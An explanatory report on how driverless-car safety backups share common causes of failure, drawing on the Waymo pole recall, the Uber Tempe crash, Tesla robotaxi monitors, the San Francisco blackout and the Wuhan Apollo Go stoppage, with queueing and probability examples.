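On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger drove through a Phoenix alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. The poles stood level with the road, with no kerb, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles, according to *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024). The car hit a pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) as it pulled over. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

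Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A car could hit a pole if four conditions held at once:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
- It lay in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

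Waymo does not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, so that the car can drive over a plastic bag but not a concrete block.

The missing edge and the low score are arguably two independent errors. They arose in different components, and Waymo repaired them separately, with new software in every car by 3 June and a new map by 6 June. The map update was intended to meet Waymo's own specifications near poles, which suggests that someone had made a mapping mistake. NHTSA's notice to the company, headed *Ads software error may cause crash*, lists only software as the affected component.

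But the alley could have caused both the map error and the perception error. Mappers usually rely on a kerb to draw a hard road edge, and this alley had no kerb beside the poles. A perception network trained mostly on poles behind kerbs may also misjudge a pole on the driving surface. Both errors would then come from the assumption that solid permanent objects stand outside the road.

In that case the alley acts like dense fog or a hard input, and the two errors coincide far more often than they would if they were unrelated. If 1 pole in 1,000 stands in such an alley, and each error occurs independently at half of those poles and nowhere else, both errors affect about 1 pole in 4,000. Multiplying their overall rates of 1 in 2,000 would give 1 in 4 million.

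A shared assumption seems the more likely explanation, although Waymo's filing does not state a cause. The map may also have hidden the perception error. Where the map showed a hard edge, the car would have avoided the pole whatever damage score the software gave it, so ordinary driving would have given little sign that the scores were wrong. Waymo could test this by counting how often its software gave low scores to poles where the map showed a hard edge, but the filing does not include that count.

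A second set of sensors would not have helped if channel B had used the same map and the same scoring software. A simpler rule for B, such as stopping for any solid object in its path, would have needed neither the map edge nor the score. But with that rule, the car would have stopped more often for harmless debris.

### Outdated maps and lost positions

Waymo's cars compare what they sense with the map, report differences and share them with the rest of the fleet, in some cases after the mapping team has checked them. This keeps the map current, but a bad update can also reach every car. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes how a bad update can arise in robots that navigate by camera. If such a robot rebuilds its map on each trip and something blocks most of its view, it stores landmarks in the wrong places and breaks that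 part of the map.

Reliably detecting every local change is still an open problem, according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Part of the difficulty is that the car needs its position to judge whether the road has changed, but it needs the map to work out its position. If every lane line appears half a metre out of place, either the map or the position estimate could be wrong. *RTMap* (2025) uses one network to both estimate position and detect changes.

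Few experiments use real road changes, because these are rare in public datasets and not labelled in detail, according to *M3TR* (2024). Researchers usually corrupt a correct map instead. *NavMapFusion* (2025) did this with a network that draws a detailed map from camera images, guided by an ordinary navigation map. On streets that were not in its training data, the network scored 26.6 out of 100 with the correct navigation map, while a similar network without one scored 22.4. The score fell to 20.1 with the map of a random spot in the area, which might not be near a road, and to 17.8 with the map of a different place where the test cars had driven.

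A plausible wrong map therefore did more harm than an implausible one, and both were worse than no map. Training with some wrong maps greatly reduced the harm. A network trained with the map of another real place in 10% of examples scored 24.0 even when it was always given a wrong map, though its score with the correct map fell to 24.7.

A wrong but plausible map causes a problem similar to mistaking one place for another that looks the same. That mistake is a risk in long tunnels, where satellite signals do not reach and the walls look much the same for hundreds of metres. Matching sensor data to the map can then fix the car's sideways position but not how far along the tunnel it is. If the car measures that distance by counting wheel rotations, a 1% error makes its position wrong by 10 metres after a kilometre, which is enough to confuse two exits. Heading errors are worse, because an uncorrected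 error of half a degree moves the car almost 90 centimetres sideways in 100 metres.

A driverless race car's position was also less certain along the track than across it. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) reports a maximum sideways error of 25 centimetres. The error along the track averaged about 30 centimetres, with a few peaks close to 2 metres, all at speeds above 250 km/h. These figures are estimates because the team had no independent measurement of the car's true position. The team used them to help decide how large an error should trigger a safe stop.

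Matching is also less reliable when snow covers the landmarks. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested how simulated snow and other problems affect 31 networks that draw maps from live sensor data. Snow was among the most damaging and reduced every lidar-only network's score by more than 80%. Drawing a map is harder than locating a vehicle on an existing one, for which a few visible buildings may be enough, but snow removes much of the same information from both tasks.

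Interference with satellite signals can affect A and B together, because their antennas are on the same roof. Jamming makes the signal disappear, which the car can detect. False signals are more dangerous because the position still looks valid. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Irvine reported simulated attacks on localization software that fused satellite, inertial and lidar data. False satellite signals pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. The attacks exploited moments when the other sources were uncertain and the filter gave the satellite position too much weight, so fusion alone was not enough to protect the car.

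### Driving without a prebuilt map

Companies disagree about whether a driverless car needs an HD map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's map as a "prior", meaning existing knowledge that the car treats as one more input alongside its sensors. Waymo finds the map especially helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. A separate AI-based system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

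Tesla's camera-only system uses no HD map, although it receives ordinary navigation maps. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that better AI cannot fully make up for the lack of HD maps, which some rivals call unnecessary. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour its head start.

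The main objections to prebuilt maps are that they are expensive and go out of date. A car that builds its own map as it drives doesn't rely on an outdated one and doesn't need to know its position to the centimetre. But its predictions may be worse. *Mind the map!* (2023) cites a 10% drop in the performance of a common forecasting method without an informative map.

Weather is another problem for maps that a car builds as it drives. A prebuilt map still shows lanes covered by snow, even if the car has trouble locating itself on it. The camera-only networks that Hao and colleagues tested kept on average only 41% to 57% of their score when the images were degraded. A car without a prebuilt map can therefore fail to detect other vehicles and the road layout at the same time. The map it builds can also change from one frame to the next. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows a lane divider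 disappearing, which leaves the planner unable to choose between changing lanes and going straight.

There is also good evidence that driving networks without a prebuilt map memorise one. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied a popular benchmark in which 90% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each network twice, once on the usual data and once on data from areas separate from the test scenes, then tested both versions on scenes neither had seen. The three networks that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when they had not trained on the same streets as the test scenes. A simple network without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

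Nearly all of the loss occurred where a training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, a network that uses cameras and lidar, the difference was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The version trained on the same streets also drew roads hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible ones. In some scenes, the networks reproduced the labelled layout of a place even where the cameras showed something different. Removing the map-drawing task from training did not close the gap.

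Earlier in 2026, Löwens, Funke and Condurache concluded that memory was unlikely to explain such networks' performance. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of one network, DrivoR, and found no loss in a test that partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two other networks and tested them on the original recordings. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than 1 point in the other cities. The sensorless network lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory probably does not account for the whole drop. Neither experiment shows how much a commercial system memorises.

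More varied training data may reduce the problem. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), networks that draw maps lost more than 35 points on unfamiliar streets when trained on the small nuScenes dataset, but about 12 points when trained on Argoverse 2. Companies have far more data than either. Their cars also spend most of their time on streets where the fleet has already driven, so memorizing streets usually helps them, but it becomes a hazard when a street changes.

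Driving without a prebuilt map therefore removes the dependence on a shared file, but the perception network still stores some map information, which is harder to inspect and correct there. Waymo could change its map on the day one of its cars drove into a flooded road, but nobody can find and edit one junction in a network's weights. If A and B contain networks trained on the same drives, both may predict a lane that no longer exists.

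For the two-channel robotaxi, a mixed design looks more promising than two channels of the same type. Channel A could use the HD map, while channel B uses only visible lane lines and free space to stop the car. A repainted lane would then tend to mislead A but not B, and snow would impair B more than A. B would lack the map's data on where a shoulder begins, so some of its stops would be in a traffic lane.

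## Safety drivers as a backup

A safety driver is a person who rides in an automated car, watches the road and takes over if the system makes a mistake. A safety driver would give the imaginary robotaxi an extra channel that shares no code, training data, chips or map with channels A and B. The driver would still not be independent of the system, because the driver's attention depends on how well the system usually drives, and darkness and glare affect human eyes as well as cameras.

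### The chance of a rescue

Like channel B, a safety driver matters only when the system fails:

P(unrescued failure) = P(system fails) × P(driver misses | system fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", and a miss includes a reaction that comes too late. If the driver were independent of the system, the last term would equal the driver's miss rate over all driving. Glare is one reason the last term can be much higher.

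Suppose somebody has to brake or steer in a million situations, 100,000 of them in strong glare. (All figures in this example and in the table below are illustrative.) The system mishandles 100 of the situations in glare and 9 of the others. A driver responding alone would miss half of the situations in glare and 5% of the rest, or 9.5% overall. But of the 109 situations that the system mishandles, the driver misses about 50, or 46%. A company that tested the driver on a random sample of situations would find a miss rate of around 9.5% and greatly overestimate how well the driver backs up the system.

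The nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA listed fit this pattern, since a human driver was the fallback in each and did not prevent the crash. They don't show how often drivers fail as a backup.

The other reason is that people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, so improving the system can make the driver a worse backup. The table is based on the assumption that this happens.

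| System fails once in | Driver misses | Unrescued failure once in | If the driver still missed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5% | 20,000 km | 20,000 km |
| 5,000 km | 40% | 12,500 km | 100,000 km |
| 50,000 km | 50% | 100,000 km | 1,000,000 km |

In the second row the system is five times better than in the first, yet the car is less safe, because the driver misses eight times as many failures. A miss rate of 5% can rise at most 20-fold, to 100%, so a system that improves by more than that makes the car safer even if the driver falls asleep. The dangerous period comes before then, when the system is good enough to make the driver inattentive but still needs a driver.

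### Experiments on attention and takeover

Drivers usually react within a few seconds once something prompts them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, gives an average of 2.72 seconds, although the means of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Drivers tend to react faster in urgent situations, and a demanding second task slows them down.

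These times probably overstate how well a safety driver would respond. An average takeover time leaves out anyone who never took over. The experiments also give participants frequent practice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a driving simulator did a memory task while the car drove itself. Each went through nine takeovers, and each alert came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and 7 seconds before a collision. A safety driver may go weeks without a dangerous failure and may get no alert when one happens.

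Drivers do respond quickly to alerts on real roads. In a field study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Tesla's Autopilot, which warned them 3,858 times about inattention. They responded within about 3 seconds on average, but usually by nudging the steering wheel, which is much easier than recognising a hazard and avoiding it.

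Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. In a 2018 track test by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, drivers supervised a car that drove without a mistake for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking straight at the object, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it. This is a direct measurement of the probability that the driver fails when the automation does: 28% for ordinary drivers facing one kind of failure. With so few people, the true figure could easily be 20% or 40%.

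Psychologists call this kind of inadequate monitoring automation complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than people whose automation varied in reliability. People detected failures very well when monitoring the engines was their only task. This suggests that a safety driver should have no other task.

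### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo SUV. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's data and cabin camera.

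| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | Looks down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looks down |
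| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", in the car's path, and begins a 1-second pause | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It based each prediction partly on the object's class, predicting that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

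If avoiding a collision required hard braking, Uber's software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not tell the driver that the pause had begun. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, that alert gave the driver 0.2 seconds, less than a third of the shortest mean takeover time in the 2025 review.

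The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, with separate software. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research in Britain found that a standard car would miss the dummy or slow down considerably.

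The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The street lighting was good enough for an attentive driver to see the pedestrian. NTSB investigators calculated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. Judging by the takeover studies, that is enough time for many drivers but not all.

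Earlier in the trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same driver took control 3 seconds later. She was a usable backup when the system detected its own problem. In the crash, the system detected the problem far too late, so she had to notice it on her own.

The driver had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She deliberately broke company rules by streaming a show, but the investigators also considered her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture.

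Uber's own decisions had weakened every layer that might have prevented the crash.

| Layer | Uber's choice before the crash | Uber's change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | Discard an object's history when its class changes | Keep the history and allow for people crossing anywhere |
| Uber's emergency braking | Wait one second, and never brake hard only to soften a crash | Brake at once in both cases |
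| Volvo's emergency braking | Switch it off in automated mode | Keep it on, with Uber's radars on another frequency |
| Second operator | Remove the second person about five months earlier | Put two people in every car |
| Supervision of drivers | Seldom check the cabin video | Alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |

The second operator's main job had been to take notes on the car's behaviour. Uber decided that a tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do alone, which also let the company run more test cars. Cruise was using two people per car at the time, according to Fortune (2019).

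Each decision had a plausible technical or business reason, and several relied on the driver to do what the machine no longer did. Uber paused the braking so that the driver could act, but left her alone in the car and rarely checked whether she was watching. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to assess the combined effect of these choices. One organisation had weakened all of the seemingly separate layers, which makes its management a common cause in the same sense as a shared bug or power supply.

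### What trained drivers prevent

Safety drivers prevent crashes, and the best evidence comes from Waymo. In 2020 the company published data on 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. Its cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its operators had not taken over, and found another 29, for a total of 47. Even if all 18 real contacts counted as misses, the operators would have missed only 38% of the total, and in many of the 18 another road user hit the Waymo car. However, the 29 depend on Waymo's own simulations of how other people would have reacted, which weakens this evidence.

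Uber's record before the Tempe crash is also consistent with safety drivers catching many of the system's mistakes. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. But nobody has published how many crashes the drivers prevented.

Supervision can find drivers who are not watching the road. When Uber did check its cabin videos, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use in less than a year, then dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber later added a second operator and live monitoring, which NTSB investigators considered a first step towards correcting the weak oversight, though they did not measure the effect.

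The evidence for live monitoring is stronger than the evidence for adding a second person. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report. Both operators watch the same reliable system, so they may relax at the same time. The second person can still take notes so that the driver can watch the road.

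### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in the car. The company had to report crashes to NHTSA but kept the descriptions confidential until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* and *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) both reproduce the descriptions of the 17 crashes, all of which happened with a monitor in the car.

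In eight of the 17, another road user hit the Tesla, often while it was standing still. In two, a remote operator was driving. The automated system was driving in the other seven. One of those involved a dog that ran into the road, and another a punctured tyre. The other five were contacts with stationary objects that an attentive person at the controls might have prevented: a pole, a kerb, a parked tow truck, a metal chain and a trailer hitch. The speeds ranged from 1 to 18 mph (2 to 29 km/h), and nobody was hurt. None of the five accounts mentions the monitor braking or steering.

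The monitors may have had little ability to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reports that Tesla moved the supervisor in the Austin service from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, where the pedals are out of reach. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in the two crashes involving a remote operator. The published federal accounts record only that a monitor was present.

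Nobody can calculate the monitors' miss rate from crash reports or crash rates either, because companies don't report the crashes that monitors prevented. Tesla's monitors would have missed half of all such contacts if they stopped five, but only 1% if they stopped 500. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles (92,000 km), but that estimate was made before the descriptions were public and did not separate the monitors' misses from collisions that other drivers caused.

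The record is small and may be incomplete. Tesla had only 59 robotaxis in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), and Electrek (2026) counted 22 separate crash reports that Tesla had filed by July. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing the company's crash reporting because Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. The letter does not single out robotaxis.

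On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so even an attentive person on board could not take over in the usual way.

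## Remote operators and network links as a backup

A car without a steering wheel can still get help from a person, but only over a network. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to give guidance when a car is in difficulty, and a small team usually serves a whole fleet. This works well when one car encounters something unusual, but much less well when a power cut or lost connection leaves hundreds of cars in difficulty at once.

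### What remote staff do and what they depend on

BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes, divides remote support into three functions. In remote monitoring, a person watches the vehicle from a distance. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes it, which the standard allows only under very limited conditions. Remote assistance lies between the two. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, defines it as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle.

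Waymo's remote staff advise its cars. If cones block the lane ahead, for example, the car sends them camera images, and a staff member tells it whether the lane is closed or suggests a path around the cones. The car's software then checks that the path is safe before driving it. Tesla's remote staff have also driven cars directly, as in two of the Austin crashes.

Remote driving demands much more of the network than remote assistance does. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so if the video reaches the operator that late, the car is already 4 metres ahead of where the operator sees it. If the link drops, an onboard system has to brake the car. With remote assistance, a late answer usually just means the car waits longer.

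Both kinds of help depend on the same steps. The operator sees only what the car's sensors send, so mud on a camera blocks the operator's view too. The images cross a mobile network to a data centre, where somebody has to be free to look at them. The answer returns the same way, and the car's computer has to act on it. Remote assistance is therefore not another channel alongside A and B, because a remote operator cannot steer the car if a voltage fault stops both computers.

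Remote operators, like safety drivers, add human judgement about unusual scenes, which helps as long as the network link works and an operator is free.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, gives the company's account.

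Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. During the blackout, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

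Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Once the fleet was large, the requests became a shared cause of failure, even though nothing in the cars had broken.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered three explanations for the pictures of Waymo cars standing in junctions and traffic lanes, and he labelled them as speculation. The blackout might have taken down the mobile networks, so that no car could reach the remote staff. The staff might have given advice that the cars' own software rejected. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's statement about the backlog, which Smith later added to his comment, fits the third explanation best but does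 not rule out the other two for some of the cars.

Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car that gets an answer from a remote operator may still be unable to move until the car in front gets one too.

Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often cope alone. But the company's account omits the number of requests, the waiting times and the number of stuck cars, so outsiders can't estimate how much its cars added to the gridlock.

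### How a small rise in requests creates a long queue

If 12 people look after 500 cars and take 30 seconds to deal with each request, together they can answer 24 requests a minute. This ratio of people to cars is realistic. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars.

On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 30 minutes of driving, which produces about 16 requests a minute across the fleet. If requests arrive at random, operators answer roughly five in six immediately, and a car stands still for about 31 seconds on average.

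Now a blackout makes each car request help once every 3 minutes of driving. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 167 requests a minute, about seven times the 24 that the staff can answer. Cars in the queue don't send new requests, though, so the queue stops growing when the cars still driving send only 24 a minute. At that point, 72 cars are driving and the other 428 are standing still.

The same result follows from the time between answers. With the staff fully occupied, each car gets an answer once every 500 × 0.5 / 12 = 20.8 minutes. It drives for 3 of those minutes and waits for the other 17.8:

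share of time waiting = 1 − 3/20.8 ≈ 86%

| Each car asks once per | Average stop per request | Share of time waiting | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of driving | 31 seconds | 2% | 9 |
| 15 minutes of driving | 5.8 minutes | 28% | 140 |
| 10 minutes of driving | 10.8 minutes | 52% | 260 |
| 3 minutes of driving | 17.8 minutes | 86% | 428 |

Remote operators can no longer keep up once cars request help more than about once every 20 minutes, which is only one and a half times the ordinary rate. A company would not see this problem in its average response time over several normal months.

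Real blackouts could be worse than the example. Operators may need more than 30 seconds to judge an unusual scene. And if robotaxis block each other, some cars still can't move after getting an answer and have to ask again. If that wastes half of the answers, the cars spend 93% of their time waiting instead of 86%.

### The Wuhan stoppage

In San Francisco, the staff seem to have been reachable but too few. In Wuhan, China, the network link may have failed on the evening of 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city.

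Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning they announced that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a "system failure", but gave no further detail on the cause. Reuters (2026) took the figure of at least 100 affected cars from a traffic officer in a published video.

The more specific details all come from passengers, outside experts and the press. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger says his car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road, and about half an hour later he heard an automated message citing a "network issue". His trip, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system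 was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, goes further. It states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping on the spot. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) presents a similar account as analysts' opinion and gives a weakness in the software's algorithms as the alternative explanation.

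A lost link is the most likely explanation, because so many cars stopped together and the service's messages indicated a network problem. But these messages don't show which part failed. An expired security certificate or a faulty update in the data centre could also look like a network problem from inside a car, even if every mobile mast were working.

The cars may not have had to stop where they did. The passenger on the ring road told Wang that his car left the main carriageway after the emergency call system finally responded, so its sensors, computer and steering could apparently still move it out of the traffic. If so, it stayed in the lane because of a rule about what to do without a connection.

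The help lines also failed, because the event that stopped the cars flooded them with calls. One passenger got through within seconds of pressing the SOS button, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But another had SOS calls cut off several times and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that passing traffic police rescued one passenger, and that a customer service agent claimed to know nothing of a widespread fault.

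### What happened afterwards

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. The authorities also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars across mainland China, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisation was back in force by 23 July.

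In early August, people in three Wuhan districts could order the cars again. 金融科技日报 describes a cautious restart on the outskirts, away from the busiest streets. In one district, users often waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August the service updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults, lost communications and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

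Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs when 金融科技日报 published its article on 5 September. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation, but no official finding appears to have come out since. The public and other robotaxi companies therefore cannot check whether the same fault could recur.

### One stopped car and a hundred

When a single car loses its connection, stopping is a defensible response because other drivers can steer around it and a recovery crew can reach it soon. Stopping may also be the least risky option when the car cannot reliably assess its situation.

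When many robotaxis stop at once, they can block both a street and the alternative routes around it, so drivers, ambulances and buses may have no way around. The stopped cars also have to share recovery crews, so each one stays in the road longer.

Suppose a car stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle. If a crew clears it after 10 minutes, the risk of a collision is about 1%. Now suppose 100 cars stop and the company has ten crews, each of which needs 10 minutes per car. The last cars wait 100 minutes, the average wait is 55 minutes, and about five of the 100 cars would be hit. With 100 times as many stopped cars, the expected number of collisions is about 500 times as high, even if traffic doesn't delay the crews.

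The rates are invented, but according to Wang, videos from Wuhan appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. Police reported no injuries.

Stopping in place, like the shutdown rule in Ariane's guidance units, is reasonable only if failures come one at a time. Analysts quoted by TechNode suspected that the "safe stop" in Wuhan had not allowed for a large-scale failure. A test with one car would not have revealed this, because a car alone on a test track can stop safely every time.

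Smith proposes a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4 for a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a Level 4 car is supposed to provide its own fallback, and a car that needs a remote operator's answer before it can leave a junction does not fully do so.

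### What China's new rules require

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), which relays the industry ministry's announcement.

The draft Chinese standard submitted for approval in June barred a Level 4 system from relying on remote assistance to drive. According to 刘 (2026), in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*, the system must keep performing the whole driving task itself while it receives assistance. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft requires the car's own system to handle the situation reasonably, according to 数智研究社. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

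In an interview reported by 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, Sun Hang, one of the drafters, said the minimal-risk response is meant to move a Level 4 car to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic and stop it there. A car that stops in the middle of a ring road does not meet that goal, whether or not it still has a network connection.

This addresses the right problem, because it requires each car to handle a lost link on its own. It is less clear how much the standard will do about simultaneous stops. The inspections the ministry describes assess a manufacturer's safety processes, its safety file and the system's performance in simulation and on roads and test tracks. The announcement does not mention a test in which an entire fleet loses its connection at once.

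Some cities also regulate remote staffing. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per test or demonstration car by default, and at least one per three cars with special approval. The operator must also send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. With one officer per three cars, the 500 cars in the queueing example would have 167 officers, and fewer than half would be busy even at one request per 3 minutes. But no officer could help a car whose link was down, and reaching 100 scattered cars within 15 minutes would take a very large recovery team.

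### Remedies and the causes they leave in place

The most effective remedy is to let cars decide more by themselves. If cars cross dark signals without asking for confirmation, a blackout no longer creates a queue of requests to remote staff, but it also means no human checks the decision. If staff prevent one dangerous crossing in 10,000, dropping the check for 7,000 crossings would add less than one dangerous crossing on average, which may be acceptable to keep hundreds of cars out of the way of fire engines. If they prevent one in 100, it would add 70. The choice therefore depends largely on how often staff overrule the car, which Waymo's account does not include. Local decisions also rely more on the driving software, so a defect in the rule for dark signals would affect every car in the fleet.

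A car that loses its link also needs a local rule for what to do next. It could finish the trip, but the company could not warn it about a flood or call it back. It could instead drive on for a limited time and then park outside the traffic lanes. Varying the time limit from car to car would keep them from all looking for parking at once. The car still needs at least one working channel and somewhere to stop, and an elevated road may have no stopping place for some distance.

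After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. A car with this information has less reason to request help at each signal. But the information normally arrives over the mobile network, which the same power cut may have disrupted, and a false outage notice could mislead every car that receives it. As a backup, a car could infer an outage after passing several dark signals in a row.

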